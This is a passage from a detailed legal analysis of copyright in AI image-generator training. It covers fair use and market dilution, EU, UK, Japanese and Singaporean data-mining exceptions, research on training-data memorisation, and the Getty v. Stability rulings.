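The fourth factor is how conduct like the defendant's, if widespread, would affect the market for a work. The simplest harm occurs when an output copies the heron painting closely enough to replace it. Developers usually answer that this is rare, as it was in *Kadrey*, where Meta's model could not be made to reproduce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

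The more important dispute is about market dilution, the theory that AI works reduce demand for human ones without copying any of them. Alsup rejected this theory because, in his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He wrote that their complaint was no different from a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works.

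Chhabria rejected that comparison because, in his view, teaching children to write is nothing like copying books to build a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought dilution could often defeat fair use, and expected it to do more harm to typical romance and spy novels than to books people buy for their author's name. But the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had barely raised the argument and offered no real evidence for it, so Meta won.

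Precedent supports Alsup's position, because courts have usually counted only harm from copies that substitute for the original's expression. The illustrator cannot sue a rival who studied her paintings and then undercut her prices. The statute's wording supports Chhabria, since it refers to the effect of "the use" on the market and does not require that the resulting product be an infringing copy. His view also doesn't give the illustrator a new right against competition. A human rival who looked at her painting online needs no excuse, but the company has copied it, and the question is only whether to excuse that copying.

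The market dilution theory fits pictures better than most books. An editor who needs a heron for a page about wetlands may accept any competent picture of one, whereas a reader who wants the next novel by a favourite author will not accept a substitute. Stock photography and routine commercial illustration are closer to the romance novels Chhabria used as an example than to literary fiction. A well-known painter with collectors would find it harder to show harm.

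The dilution theory has a causation problem that neither judge fully solved. Adobe released Firefly, an image generator, in 2023 and said it had trained the model on its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and public-domain works. Bloomberg later reported that about 5% of the training images were themselves AI-generated, some by Midjourney. If illustrators lose as much work to Firefly as to Midjourney, the technology causes the harm and the unlicensed copying adds little to it. A claimant would have to show that illustrators lost more work to generators trained without permission than they would have lost to licensed ones, perhaps because the unlicensed generators are better, cheaper or able to imitate more styles.

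### What happened to demand for human-made images

Economists have measured the fall in demand mainly on freelance websites. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large international platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After the main image generators came out, posts for image-creation jobs, such as graphic design and 3D modelling, fell by 17% relative to posts for jobs that generative AI could not easily do, such as video and audio work.

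Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment*, followed individual freelancers on Upwork. After the release of DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, freelancers offering design, image editing and art got about 3.7% fewer jobs a month and earned about 9.4% less a month, compared with freelancers in less exposed occupations. These findings are compatible with those of the first study, which counted advertised jobs rather than the work of people already on the platform.

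Goldberg and Lam (2025) provide closer evidence for the illustrator's case in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, a study of a stock-image marketplace that had begun to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of images on offer and total sales rose, while artists who did not use AI lost ground to those who did. Buyers were better off overall, so a developer could cite the same study to show a public benefit, which courts must consider under *Google v. Oracle*.

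These studies provide substantial evidence of dilution for commercial images, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had nothing comparable. But a court would need more. Two of the studies measure demand for new commissions, while the fourth factor concerns the market for existing works such as the heron painting. None separates generators trained on unlicensed pictures from those trained on licensed ones. The freelance data also come from the first year or so of these tools, when the pictures were much worse than they are now, so the losses may have grown since.

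### The market for training pictures

The illustrator can also argue that the company deprived her of a licence fee for training. Judges disagree about whether this loss counts. In *Ross*, Bibas held that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough, as Ballard Spahr (2025) reported. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such a market. Chhabria called the argument circular, as Lemley and Casey had, because it assumes a right to the fee.

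Courts have long tried to avoid this circularity by counting only harm to licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", as the Second Circuit put it in the photocopying case *Texaco*. Such a market now exists for images used in AI training. Reuters reported in 2024 that Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon had each agreed to pay Shutterstock an initial $25 million to $50 million. Freepik, a Spanish picture library, said it had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies for two to four cents per image.

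At Freepik's price, a licence for every English-captioned pair in LAION-5B would cost between $46 million and $93 million. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the computing cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. A large technology company could easily have afforded the licence, but the cost might have stopped a start-up from building the model. The illustrator would have earned a few cents for her heron picture.

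These prices show that it is possible to license pictures for training at scale, which helps copyright owners, but they also suggest that the income lost on any one picture is tiny, which helps AI developers. The market also covers agencies' collections much better than it covers the millions of people who post pictures on their own sites. A court could therefore reasonably find that Getty Images lost a licensing market but that an illustrator who posts work on a personal site did not.

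### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department

The US Copyright Office accepted the dilution theory in its report on training, released in a pre-publication version on 9 May 2025, before either California ruling. The Office concluded that some training would be fair and some would not. It thought training a general model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, but that training on one type of work to make more works for the same audience was "at best, modestly transformative". Its example was a model trained on sound recordings to produce new recordings, but an image generator trained on pictures fits the description equally well.

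The Office warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute markets, even when the output only imitates a style. It also thought lost licensing fees should count against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh against a developer without being decisive. It recommended letting licensing develop without government intervention for now.

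Developers can fairly object to the dilution theory because the Office itself called it "uncharted territory" and had no case applying it to non-infringing works. *Kadrey* gave the theory some judicial support six weeks after the report. Judges need not follow the report. The White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after the report's release, and she sued over her dismissal.

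The Justice Department took nearly the opposite position on 1 September 2026, when it filed a statement in the New York litigation against OpenAI. Its main argument, as Sag (2026) summarises it in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, is that training a large language model is highly transformative and that courts should judge it separately from any infringing output the model later produces. Sag, a law professor who has defended non-expressive copying for years, mostly agrees. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reports that the department also made a policy argument that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage.

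Separating training from output makes sense for infringement, since the two involve different copies and often different people. It works less well for the first fair use factor, because if a judge must ignore what the model produces, the purpose of training will nearly always look different from the purpose of the original. Four weeks later, the Third Circuit did the opposite and judged Ross's training by the product it was for. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters had told that court the filing did not support Ross.

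The department's argument about competition is one for Congress. Competitiveness might count as a public benefit, but the same argument would apply to any cost that American companies bear and their foreign rivals do not. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) accepts the department's view of fair use while denying that the department has any credibility. The filing may not represent a settled government position, since Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that it surprised key agencies. It is also about language models, so a developer of image generators who cites it still has to explain why a model that only makes pictures deserves the same treatment.

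### The pending cases on lyrics and news

No court had ruled on fair use in either of the two most closely watched cases by early December 2026. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee in March to rule that training Claude on the lyrics to 499 songs was infringement and not fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). In April, Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling, arguing that it had used the lyrics along with billions of other works and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers.

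Lee heard the motions on 21 October without deciding them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She appeared open to the defence that day and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her complaint suggests that she thinks she needs to know what the model produces before she can assess the training. On 4 November a California judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but let them amend the complaint.

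*Concord* matters to illustrators because lyrics, like pictures, are short, highly creative and often licensed, and because the publishers allege that Claude both reproduces their works and competes with them. The court could rule on market dilution with the kind of evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*.

The OpenAI litigation combines about a dozen suits by authors and news publishers, including *The New York Times*, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked in September for a ruling without trial, and that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Several of the briefs attack the market dilution theory, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

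Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, which held that Google's book scanning was fair use but counted lost licensing revenue against fair use in *Texaco*. He could rule for OpenAI on training because a chatbot does many things besides write news, but that reasoning would do little to help Midjourney or Stability AI. A ruling that accepted or rejected market dilution in principle would be much more useful to the judges hearing the image cases, although they are bound by the Ninth Circuit and could still disagree with him.

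## Training under European, British and Asian law

In the United States, a developer who copies the heron painting for training cannot be sure the copying was lawful until a judge has weighed the fair use factors. Many other countries instead have a text and data mining exception, which permits copying for automated analysis on fixed conditions. A developer who meets all the conditions needs no permission and owes no fee. The exception does not depend on whether the model is transformative or whether illustrators lose work to it.

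Fixed conditions should be more predictable than fair use, but courts still have to interpret them. The two most important European cases were undecided in early December 2026.

### Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 directive

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Member states must allow it in two situations.

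Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries, museums and archives copy works for scientific research. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Copyright owners cannot opt out of Article 3 or override it by contract.

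Article 4 lets anyone mine for any purpose, including profit, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, but for works posted online they must do this in a machine-readable form.

Both articles require lawful access. Under the directive's preamble, this includes access to content freely available online, so a developer has lawful access to the scan on the illustrator's portfolio site. But The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that a Munich court found no lawful access where Suno, a music generator, had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions.

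The usual machine-readable opt-out is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should avoid. It applies only to the website it is on, so the illustrator's own file does not cover a copy of the heron picture on a client's blog. An artist who posts on a large platform may also be unable to edit the platform's file. Opting out after a model has been trained does not remove anything from the model.

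### Whether Article 4 covers image generators

Developers have a strong argument that training fits the definition of mining. A training program analyses pictures automatically, and much of what it learns is correlation, such as the link between the word "heron" and long thin legs. The definition does not limit how the miner uses the information afterwards.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also supports the view that Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive covers training. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under that article. This requirement would make little sense if the article did not cover training, because developers would then need permission from every copyright owner, including those who had never opted out.

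Copyright owners reply that legislators in 2019 were thinking of research tools and data analysis, and that a generator uses what it learns from pictures to make competing ones. They also rely on the three-step test, which applies to all the EU's copyright exceptions. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. Picture agencies now sell training licences, so owners can argue that training without a licence conflicts with the normal exploitation of pictures. Applying the test requires some of the case-by-case judgement that fixed conditions were supposed to avoid.

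In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a 2025 case about song lyrics, the Munich court took a middle position. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, the exception covers copying to assemble the training data but not copying during training itself, which does more than prepare for mining. The model had memorised the lyrics, and the court's reasoning is less persuasive for a picture that leaves no recognisable trace in the weights. The wording of Article 4 favours developers, and the copyright owners' strongest argument is the three-step test.

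### *Kneschke v. LAION*

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, found "heaps" of his photos in a LAION dataset, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them, and LAION replied that it kept only links to pictures online. But it had downloaded the pictures to check them against their captions, and Kneschke sued in Hamburg over that copying.

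The case concerns one photograph. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of it from a stock agency's website while building LAION-5B. The website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". These facts come from a press release by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

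#### The Hamburg rulings

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It held that Germany's version of Article 3 allowed LAION to copy the photograph for scientific research, so it did not matter whether the agency had opted out. The court still commented on Article 4, suggesting that an opt-out written in ordinary language in a website's terms could be valid.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the result on 10 December 2025 but disagreed about the opt-out. It accepted that the download was a copy and that neither Kneschke nor his agency had agreed to it, but held that both exceptions applied. The court considered comparing a photograph with its caption to be mining, because whether they match is information. It therefore did not have to decide whether training a generator is also mining.

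The court said that an opt-out must be machine-readable and that Kneschke had not proved that the agency's opt-out was machine-readable with the technology of late 2021. Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026) explains that an automated process must be able to interpret the text as well as capture it.

Kneschke has a good reply, since the directive's preamble lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable ways to opt out. The court's focus on 2021 also limits its ruling. Language models can now easily read a sentence banning bots, so the same words might be a valid opt-out from a download in 2026. But a program that visits billions of addresses would have to find and interpret each website's terms, which takes far more work than reading a standard file.

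Other European courts have been strict about the form of an opt-out. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* describes a Danish appeal ruling of May 2026 that rejected a plain-language opt-out on a property website and cited the Hamburg decision. In 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected a robots.txt file that named only certain AI bots. An owner who wants to be safe therefore has to use a standard format to block all mining programs.

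The Hamburg appeal court took a broader view of research, holding that building a dataset qualifies if the process is methodical, verifiable and aimed at producing knowledge later. It did not count commercial developers' access to the dataset against LAION, because LAION had made it available to everyone. The ruling could encourage companies to leave the collection of training data to non-profits. But LAION distributes only links, so a company like Stability AI has to download the images again and cannot rely on LAION's research exception to do so.

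#### The Federal Court of Justice

The appeal court let Kneschke appeal further because the legal questions matter well beyond his case. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026 and gave no judgment that day. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a copy and stressed that the case was only about creating the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained a model on it.

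Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. LAION's argument is stronger, because its software repeated the comparison billions of times and the German statute defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works.

The court had not ruled by early December. It will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may not end the case, because German judges must refer unresolved questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Kneschke has lost twice, and the appeal court's ruling stands for now.

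### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice has its first case about generative AI. The case involves Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, for a summary of the article. The summary included a 25-metre pool and critics with environmental concerns, neither of which was in the article.

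The publisher sued Google under Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which gives press publishers their own right over online use of their publications. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether Gemini's answers infringed that right and whether the mining exception covered training. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the Court to be cautious.

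Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, in his view, an answer based on an article Gemini has retrieved can infringe in two situations. The first is where Gemini bypassed a paywall or another barrier to scraping to retrieve the article. The second is where the answer follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer need the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. The dolphin summary does not appear to infringe, since Gemini had invented much of it.

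Szpunar's comments on training matter more for pictures. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he advises the Court not to answer the training questions, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He answers them anyway but warns that some of his views are provisional. He thinks that training involves copying protected works, that the mining exception permits this in principle, and that the three-step test does not change the result. This reasoning does not seem to depend on whether the works are articles or photographs.

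Szpunar's view of market harm is close to Judge Alsup's in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), Szpunar accepted that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but said that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such. He also thought that individual licences would be expensive to negotiate.

Schrepel, who studies competition law, objects that Szpunar assumed publishers could bargain by blocking bots. Szpunar himself noted that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find. Many illustrators face the same choice because they post their work so that clients can find it. The directive gives owners a right to opt out, but an opt-out that hides an artist from potential clients is a poor substitute for being able to refuse permission.

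The Court of Justice had not ruled by early December. Its judges often follow an advocate general's opinion but do not have to. If they accept Szpunar's advice and treat the training questions as hypothetical, they will give no binding answer on training, and *Kneschke* could be the next opportunity for one.

### The AI Act's copyright duties

An opt-out is of little use to an illustrator who cannot tell whether developers respect it. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law that includes identifying and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's guidelines indicate that a sufficiently large text-to-image model counts as general-purpose. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3%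 of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summary is less informative than artists had hoped. Under the Commission's template, a large developer lists the top tenth of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A big stock agency would probably appear on the list, but the illustrator's portfolio site almost certainly would not, so she would still have no way to find out whether the developer had copied the heron.

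The preamble to the AI Act says that developers who sell in the EU should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they train their models. This is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with weaker rules. The preamble does not clearly extend EU copyright law to copies made outside the EU, because preambles help judges interpret a law but do not create separate obligations.

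In November 2026, eleven member states called for new rules. A draft report for the European Parliament had already suggested a register of opt-outs and a collective payment system, according to lecture notes by Hahn (2025), in *Fortbildung 2025*. A register could help artists if it attached the opt-out to a picture instead of a website, because the opt-out would then apply to every copy of the picture online. Collective payment would help artists whose work developers have already used, though the prices agencies have accepted suggest it would pay very little per picture.

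### The same photograph in Britain, Japan and Singapore

Suppose a company downloads a photograph like Kneschke's to train an image generator it plans to sell. Anyone can view the photograph, but the website's terms forbid bots in plain language. Whether the download is legal depends on where the company makes the copy.

#### Britain

In Britain the company needs a licence, because section 29A of the 1988 Act permits computational analysis only for non-commercial research. A university could copy the photograph for a research project, and the website's terms could not prevent it. But the university could not pass its copy to a company or use it for anything else.

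The British government has tried twice to widen this exception. It dropped the plan that followed its 2021 consultation, then in December 2024 proposed an exception much like Article 4, with an opt-out. Of respondents to the online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% supported the government's proposal. Anyone could respond, and creative organisations had campaigned, so these figures reflect how strongly creators felt rather than what the public thinks. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out plan, but it did not choose a replacement, so section 29A remains the law.

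#### Japan

Japan's law is much more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work in any way necessary, as long as their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses or let others do so. Data analysis is one of the article's examples. The exception covers commercial training and has no opt-out, so the company could normally use the photograph despite the website's terms.

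The exception does not cover a developer who trains a model on one photographer's work so that it will reproduce her expression, because that developer intends people to enjoy the expression. It also does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. In its 2024 guidance, which does not bind the courts, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The guidance adds that blocking bots with robots.txt can be a sign that an owner plans to sell such a database. A stock agency that licenses training sets might therefore have a claim where a photographer with a personal website would not.

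The agency says that competition from pictures in a similar style does not by itself count as unreasonable prejudice. Japan has thus largely rejected the market dilution theory at the training stage, although the word "unreasonably" leaves courts some room to reconsider.

#### Singapore

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes. This analysis includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, and the Act gives the example of training a program to recognise images. A court could decide that generating images is different, but the definition isn't limited to recognition.

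The company must have lawful access, which it would not have if it circumvented a paywall. It generally cannot use a copy that it knows to be infringing. Contract terms that exclude the exception are void, so the agency's ban on bots probably would not stop the company. It may share its copies only for verifying its results or for collaborative research. This limit could matter a great deal to a developer who releases a model's weights, if a court decides that the weights contain copies of the training pictures.

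The table shows the probable result for three versions of the example, assuming that nobody circumvents a technical barrier.

| Place of copying | University research | Commercial training, plain-language ban on bots | Commercial training, machine-readable opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Allowed | Allowed on the Hamburg appeal court's reasoning, if Article 4 covers training | Needs a licence |
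| Britain | Allowed if non-commercial | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Japan | Allowed | Usually allowed | Usually allowed, but riskier if the owner sells training data |
| Singapore | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Copyright is territorial, so a company can copy pictures where the rules suit it and then offer the model elsewhere. During its London trial, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Britain's strict rule therefore protects photographers less than it appears to, and it may not earn them any licence fees either if it mainly moves training abroad.

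Training a model outside Europe doesn't always keep a developer out of European courts. In the Suno case, the Munich court held that it could rule on training in the United States. It applied American law and, after a 30-page analysis of fair use, found that the training infringed copyright. American courts need not follow that analysis, but a developer with customers in Germany now has to take it into account.

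## Does a trained model contain copies of its training images?

If a model's weights contain the illustrator's picture of a heron, anyone who shares the model may be copying that picture again, even if the copying done during training was lawful. If the weights contain only patterns common to many pictures of herons, sharing the model probably copies nothing that belongs to her.

People who argue about this often confuse three claims: that the model stores its training images, much as a folder on a disk does, that it can reproduce some of them, and that it has learned statistical patterns from them.

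Hardly anyone disputes that models learn patterns from their training images. No part of the weights file opens as a picture, but the question is harder for images the model can reproduce. When researchers typed "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, into Stable Diffusion, it produced a near-duplicate of her Wikipedia photograph. Three words and some random noise cannot specify a particular photograph, so most of the information must have come from the weights. Courts have disagreed on whether weights that can reproduce an image are legally a copy of it.

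### The size of the weights

Professor Brox, Stability's technical expert in the London trial, compared file sizes to show that the model could not store all of its training images. LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, which is about 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte file containing the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

That comparison favours Stability a little, because the company trained on subsets of LAION-5B, but a smaller number gives much the same result. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, put the training set at 160 million images. That leaves about 21 bytes of weights for each image, just enough to store the words "heron in yellow coat" in plain text. The average picture in LAION-5B takes up roughly 38,000 bytes, and no compression method could shrink 160 million varied pictures to 21 bytes each and still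 recover them all.

The calculation shows that the model can't store all of its training pictures, but it could still store some of them, because 21 bytes per picture is only an average and training does not divide the space equally. A hundred pictures of average size would take up about four megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the file. The model might need even less space, since it can build much of a memorised portrait from what it has learned about faces in general.

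### The 2023 extraction experiment

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence that image generators memorise images. The paper tested whether someone could recover training images from Stable Diffusion just by prompting it.

The researchers started with pictures that appeared many times in the training data, because earlier work on language models suggested that a model was much more likely to memorise these. To find them, they used CLIP to turn each of the 160 million training images into a list of 512 numbers and looked for images with nearly the same list. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all.

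The researchers compared the 500 pictures with each other. A prompt for a heron normally gives a different heron with each seed, so if at least ten of the 500 came out almost identical, the researchers flagged them as probably memorized from one training image. Many pictures scored as similar only because they had the same grey background, so the researchers cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged a pair by the tiles that differed most.

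Finally, they compared the flagged pictures with the training images. They measured the distance between two pictures, a and b, as

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where d is the number of values that make up each picture and every value lies between 0 and 1. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. The researchers counted a picture as extracted if the distance was 0.15 or less, and 94 pictures passed. They also inspected the 1,000 likeliest candidates by eye, which brought the total to 109. The Lotz photograph had a distance of 0.031. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

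Nasr and colleagues ran similar tests on Imagen, a Google model that was not public, and on small models they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures.

| Model | What the researchers tried to recover | Pictures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | The 350,000 most duplicated images | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | The 10,000 most unusual images | 0 |
| Imagen | The 1,000 most duplicated images | 23 |
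| Imagen | The 500 most unusual images | 3, each of which appeared only once in the data |
| 16 small models | Any of the CIFAR-10 images, without prompts | 1,280 |

Most of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the researchers searched among duplicated pictures. Their failure to recover any of the 10,000 unusual images suggests that duplication does matter for Stable Diffusion, but the Imagen results show that a model can memorise a picture it was given only once. Imagen had more than twice as many parameters as Stable Diffusion, a smaller dataset and longer training. The researchers concluded that Imagen memorised at a much higher rate, although its 23 out of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 109 out of 350,000.

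Both sides in the copyright debate misuse the figure of 109, which is the number of training pictures the researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion. The model may have memorised more, because the researchers tried only some captions, generated 500 pictures for each and applied a strict test. The figure also doesn't show that copying is common in ordinary use, since only about one in 3,200 of the pictures most likely to be memorised came out. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognisable Obama who matched no particular training image, and they did not count it as a copy.

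The recovered pictures were mostly photographs of people (58%), followed by products for sale (17%) and logos or posters (14%). Art and other graphics made up the rest. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse, and most of the others had no notice.

Stable Diffusion would therefore probably not reproduce a scan that the illustrator posted once on her portfolio site. It would be much more likely to reproduce the heron if the image had become a popular poster that hundreds of shops displayed online with the same caption.

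### Later research on memorisation

The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation, and that extraction succeeds more often as the level of duplication rises. But removing duplicates doesn't eliminate memorisation. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4 with far less computing than the earlier attack had needed. Some were what he called "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a picture and varies the rest. Models trained on deduplicated data still produced these.

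Template verbatims matter for copyright because a picture can infringe without matching the whole original. A copy of the illustrator's composition with a different pattern on the raincoat might not register as a match in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, yet still be substantially similar to her painting. Counts of near-identical pictures will leave out such cases.

Searches for memorised images will also miss pictures that nobody knew to look for. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier attacks needed extra help, such as the original captions, access to the training set or the filtering of huge numbers of outputs. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing. An artist is better placed than a general auditor to find her own picture, because she knows what it looks like and probably knows its caption.

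*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) explains why memorisation is the exception. It found that models start to produce good new pictures at about the same point in training regardless of the dataset's size, but start to memorise later when the dataset is larger. Developers with very large datasets can therefore stop training before most memorisation begins. A picture repeated hundreds of times in the dataset would be much less protected from memorisation, because the model is trained on it far more often than on the others.

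Kamb and Ganguli's *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* gives some support to critics who call image generators collage machines. It shows that certain small diffusion models make new pictures largely by combining patches from different training images, and its theory closely predicted their output from the training set. The theory worked less well for models with attention, a component that relates distant parts of a picture and that Stable Diffusion also uses. Even if a large model worked this way, an artist would still need to find enough of her own expression in the patches, which may be too small or too ordinary for copyright to protect.

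### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held in the High Court that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The judgment is widely cited for the proposition that a model is not a copy of its training data, but the facts were unusually favourable to Stability.

Getty abandoned most of its case before the end of the trial. It dropped the training claim because it could not connect the training to Britain. It also dropped its claim that Stable Diffusion's outputs infringed copyright, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples, and that block gave Getty most of what it wanted. Dropping these two claims also ended Getty's claim about its rights in its database. A further ruling on 16 December, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), formally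 dismissed the three claims but required the order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them.

The remaining copyright claim was about imports. British law forbids people to import or deal commercially in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because Stability had made them by repeatedly exposing them to unlicensed copies of Getty's photographs, which would have infringed copyright if done in Britain. Getty accepted that the weights did not contain any of its photographs.

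Stability replied that only a physical object can be an article. Smith rejected this because people now store electronic copies in the cloud and Parliament had meant to cover storage in any medium. But she agreed with Stability that an infringing copy has to be a copy. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), a memory chip had been an infringing copy only for the moment when it held data copied from a game. The weights had never held a photograph, and she described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

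Getty had a reasonable argument from the wording, because the statute's test is whether making an article infringed copyright, and it does not require the article to contain the work. Getty's reading would also stop a developer from avoiding British copyright by training a model abroad and then selling it in Britain. But it could reach much too far. A history book written with the help of illegally photocopied articles might become an infringing copy of those articles, even if it quoted none of them. Smith's reading avoids that result and gives the word "copy" its ordinary meaning.

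#### What Getty did not try to prove

The judgment gives much less guidance on pictures that a model has memorised. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of training images, but the High Court of Justice found no evidence that it had memorised any of the photographs in the case. Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, notes that the ruling rested on complex factual findings and Getty's concessions as well as on a point of law. A photographer who could extract her own picture from the weights would have a different case, and Smith's reasoning might even help her, because Smith treated the presence of a copy as what matters.

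#### The watermarks

Getty won a small part of its trademark claim. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added a distorted Getty Images or iStock watermark to their pictures. The model had trained on many photographs with the same watermark, so it learned to reproduce the watermark even where it had not memorised any of the photographs.

Smith found that Stability had infringed the iStock marks with version 1 of the model, where users reached it through Stability's own services, and the Getty Images marks with version 2. The second finding rested on a single example, a picture of a Japanese temple garden. She found no evidence that any British user had generated the watermarks with later versions, and she rejected the claim that the pictures had damaged Getty's reputation. She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

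#### The appeal

In December 2025, Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", calling the point novel and important, but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026 and had not given judgment by early December. Pinsent Masons previewed the hearing in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

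Fairhurst warns that if Getty wins, businesses might be unable to possess, sell or distribute in Britain any model whose training would have infringed British copyright. Britain's data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so this could include most of the leading image generators, even if they had memorised nothing.

### The Munich rulings on memorised songs

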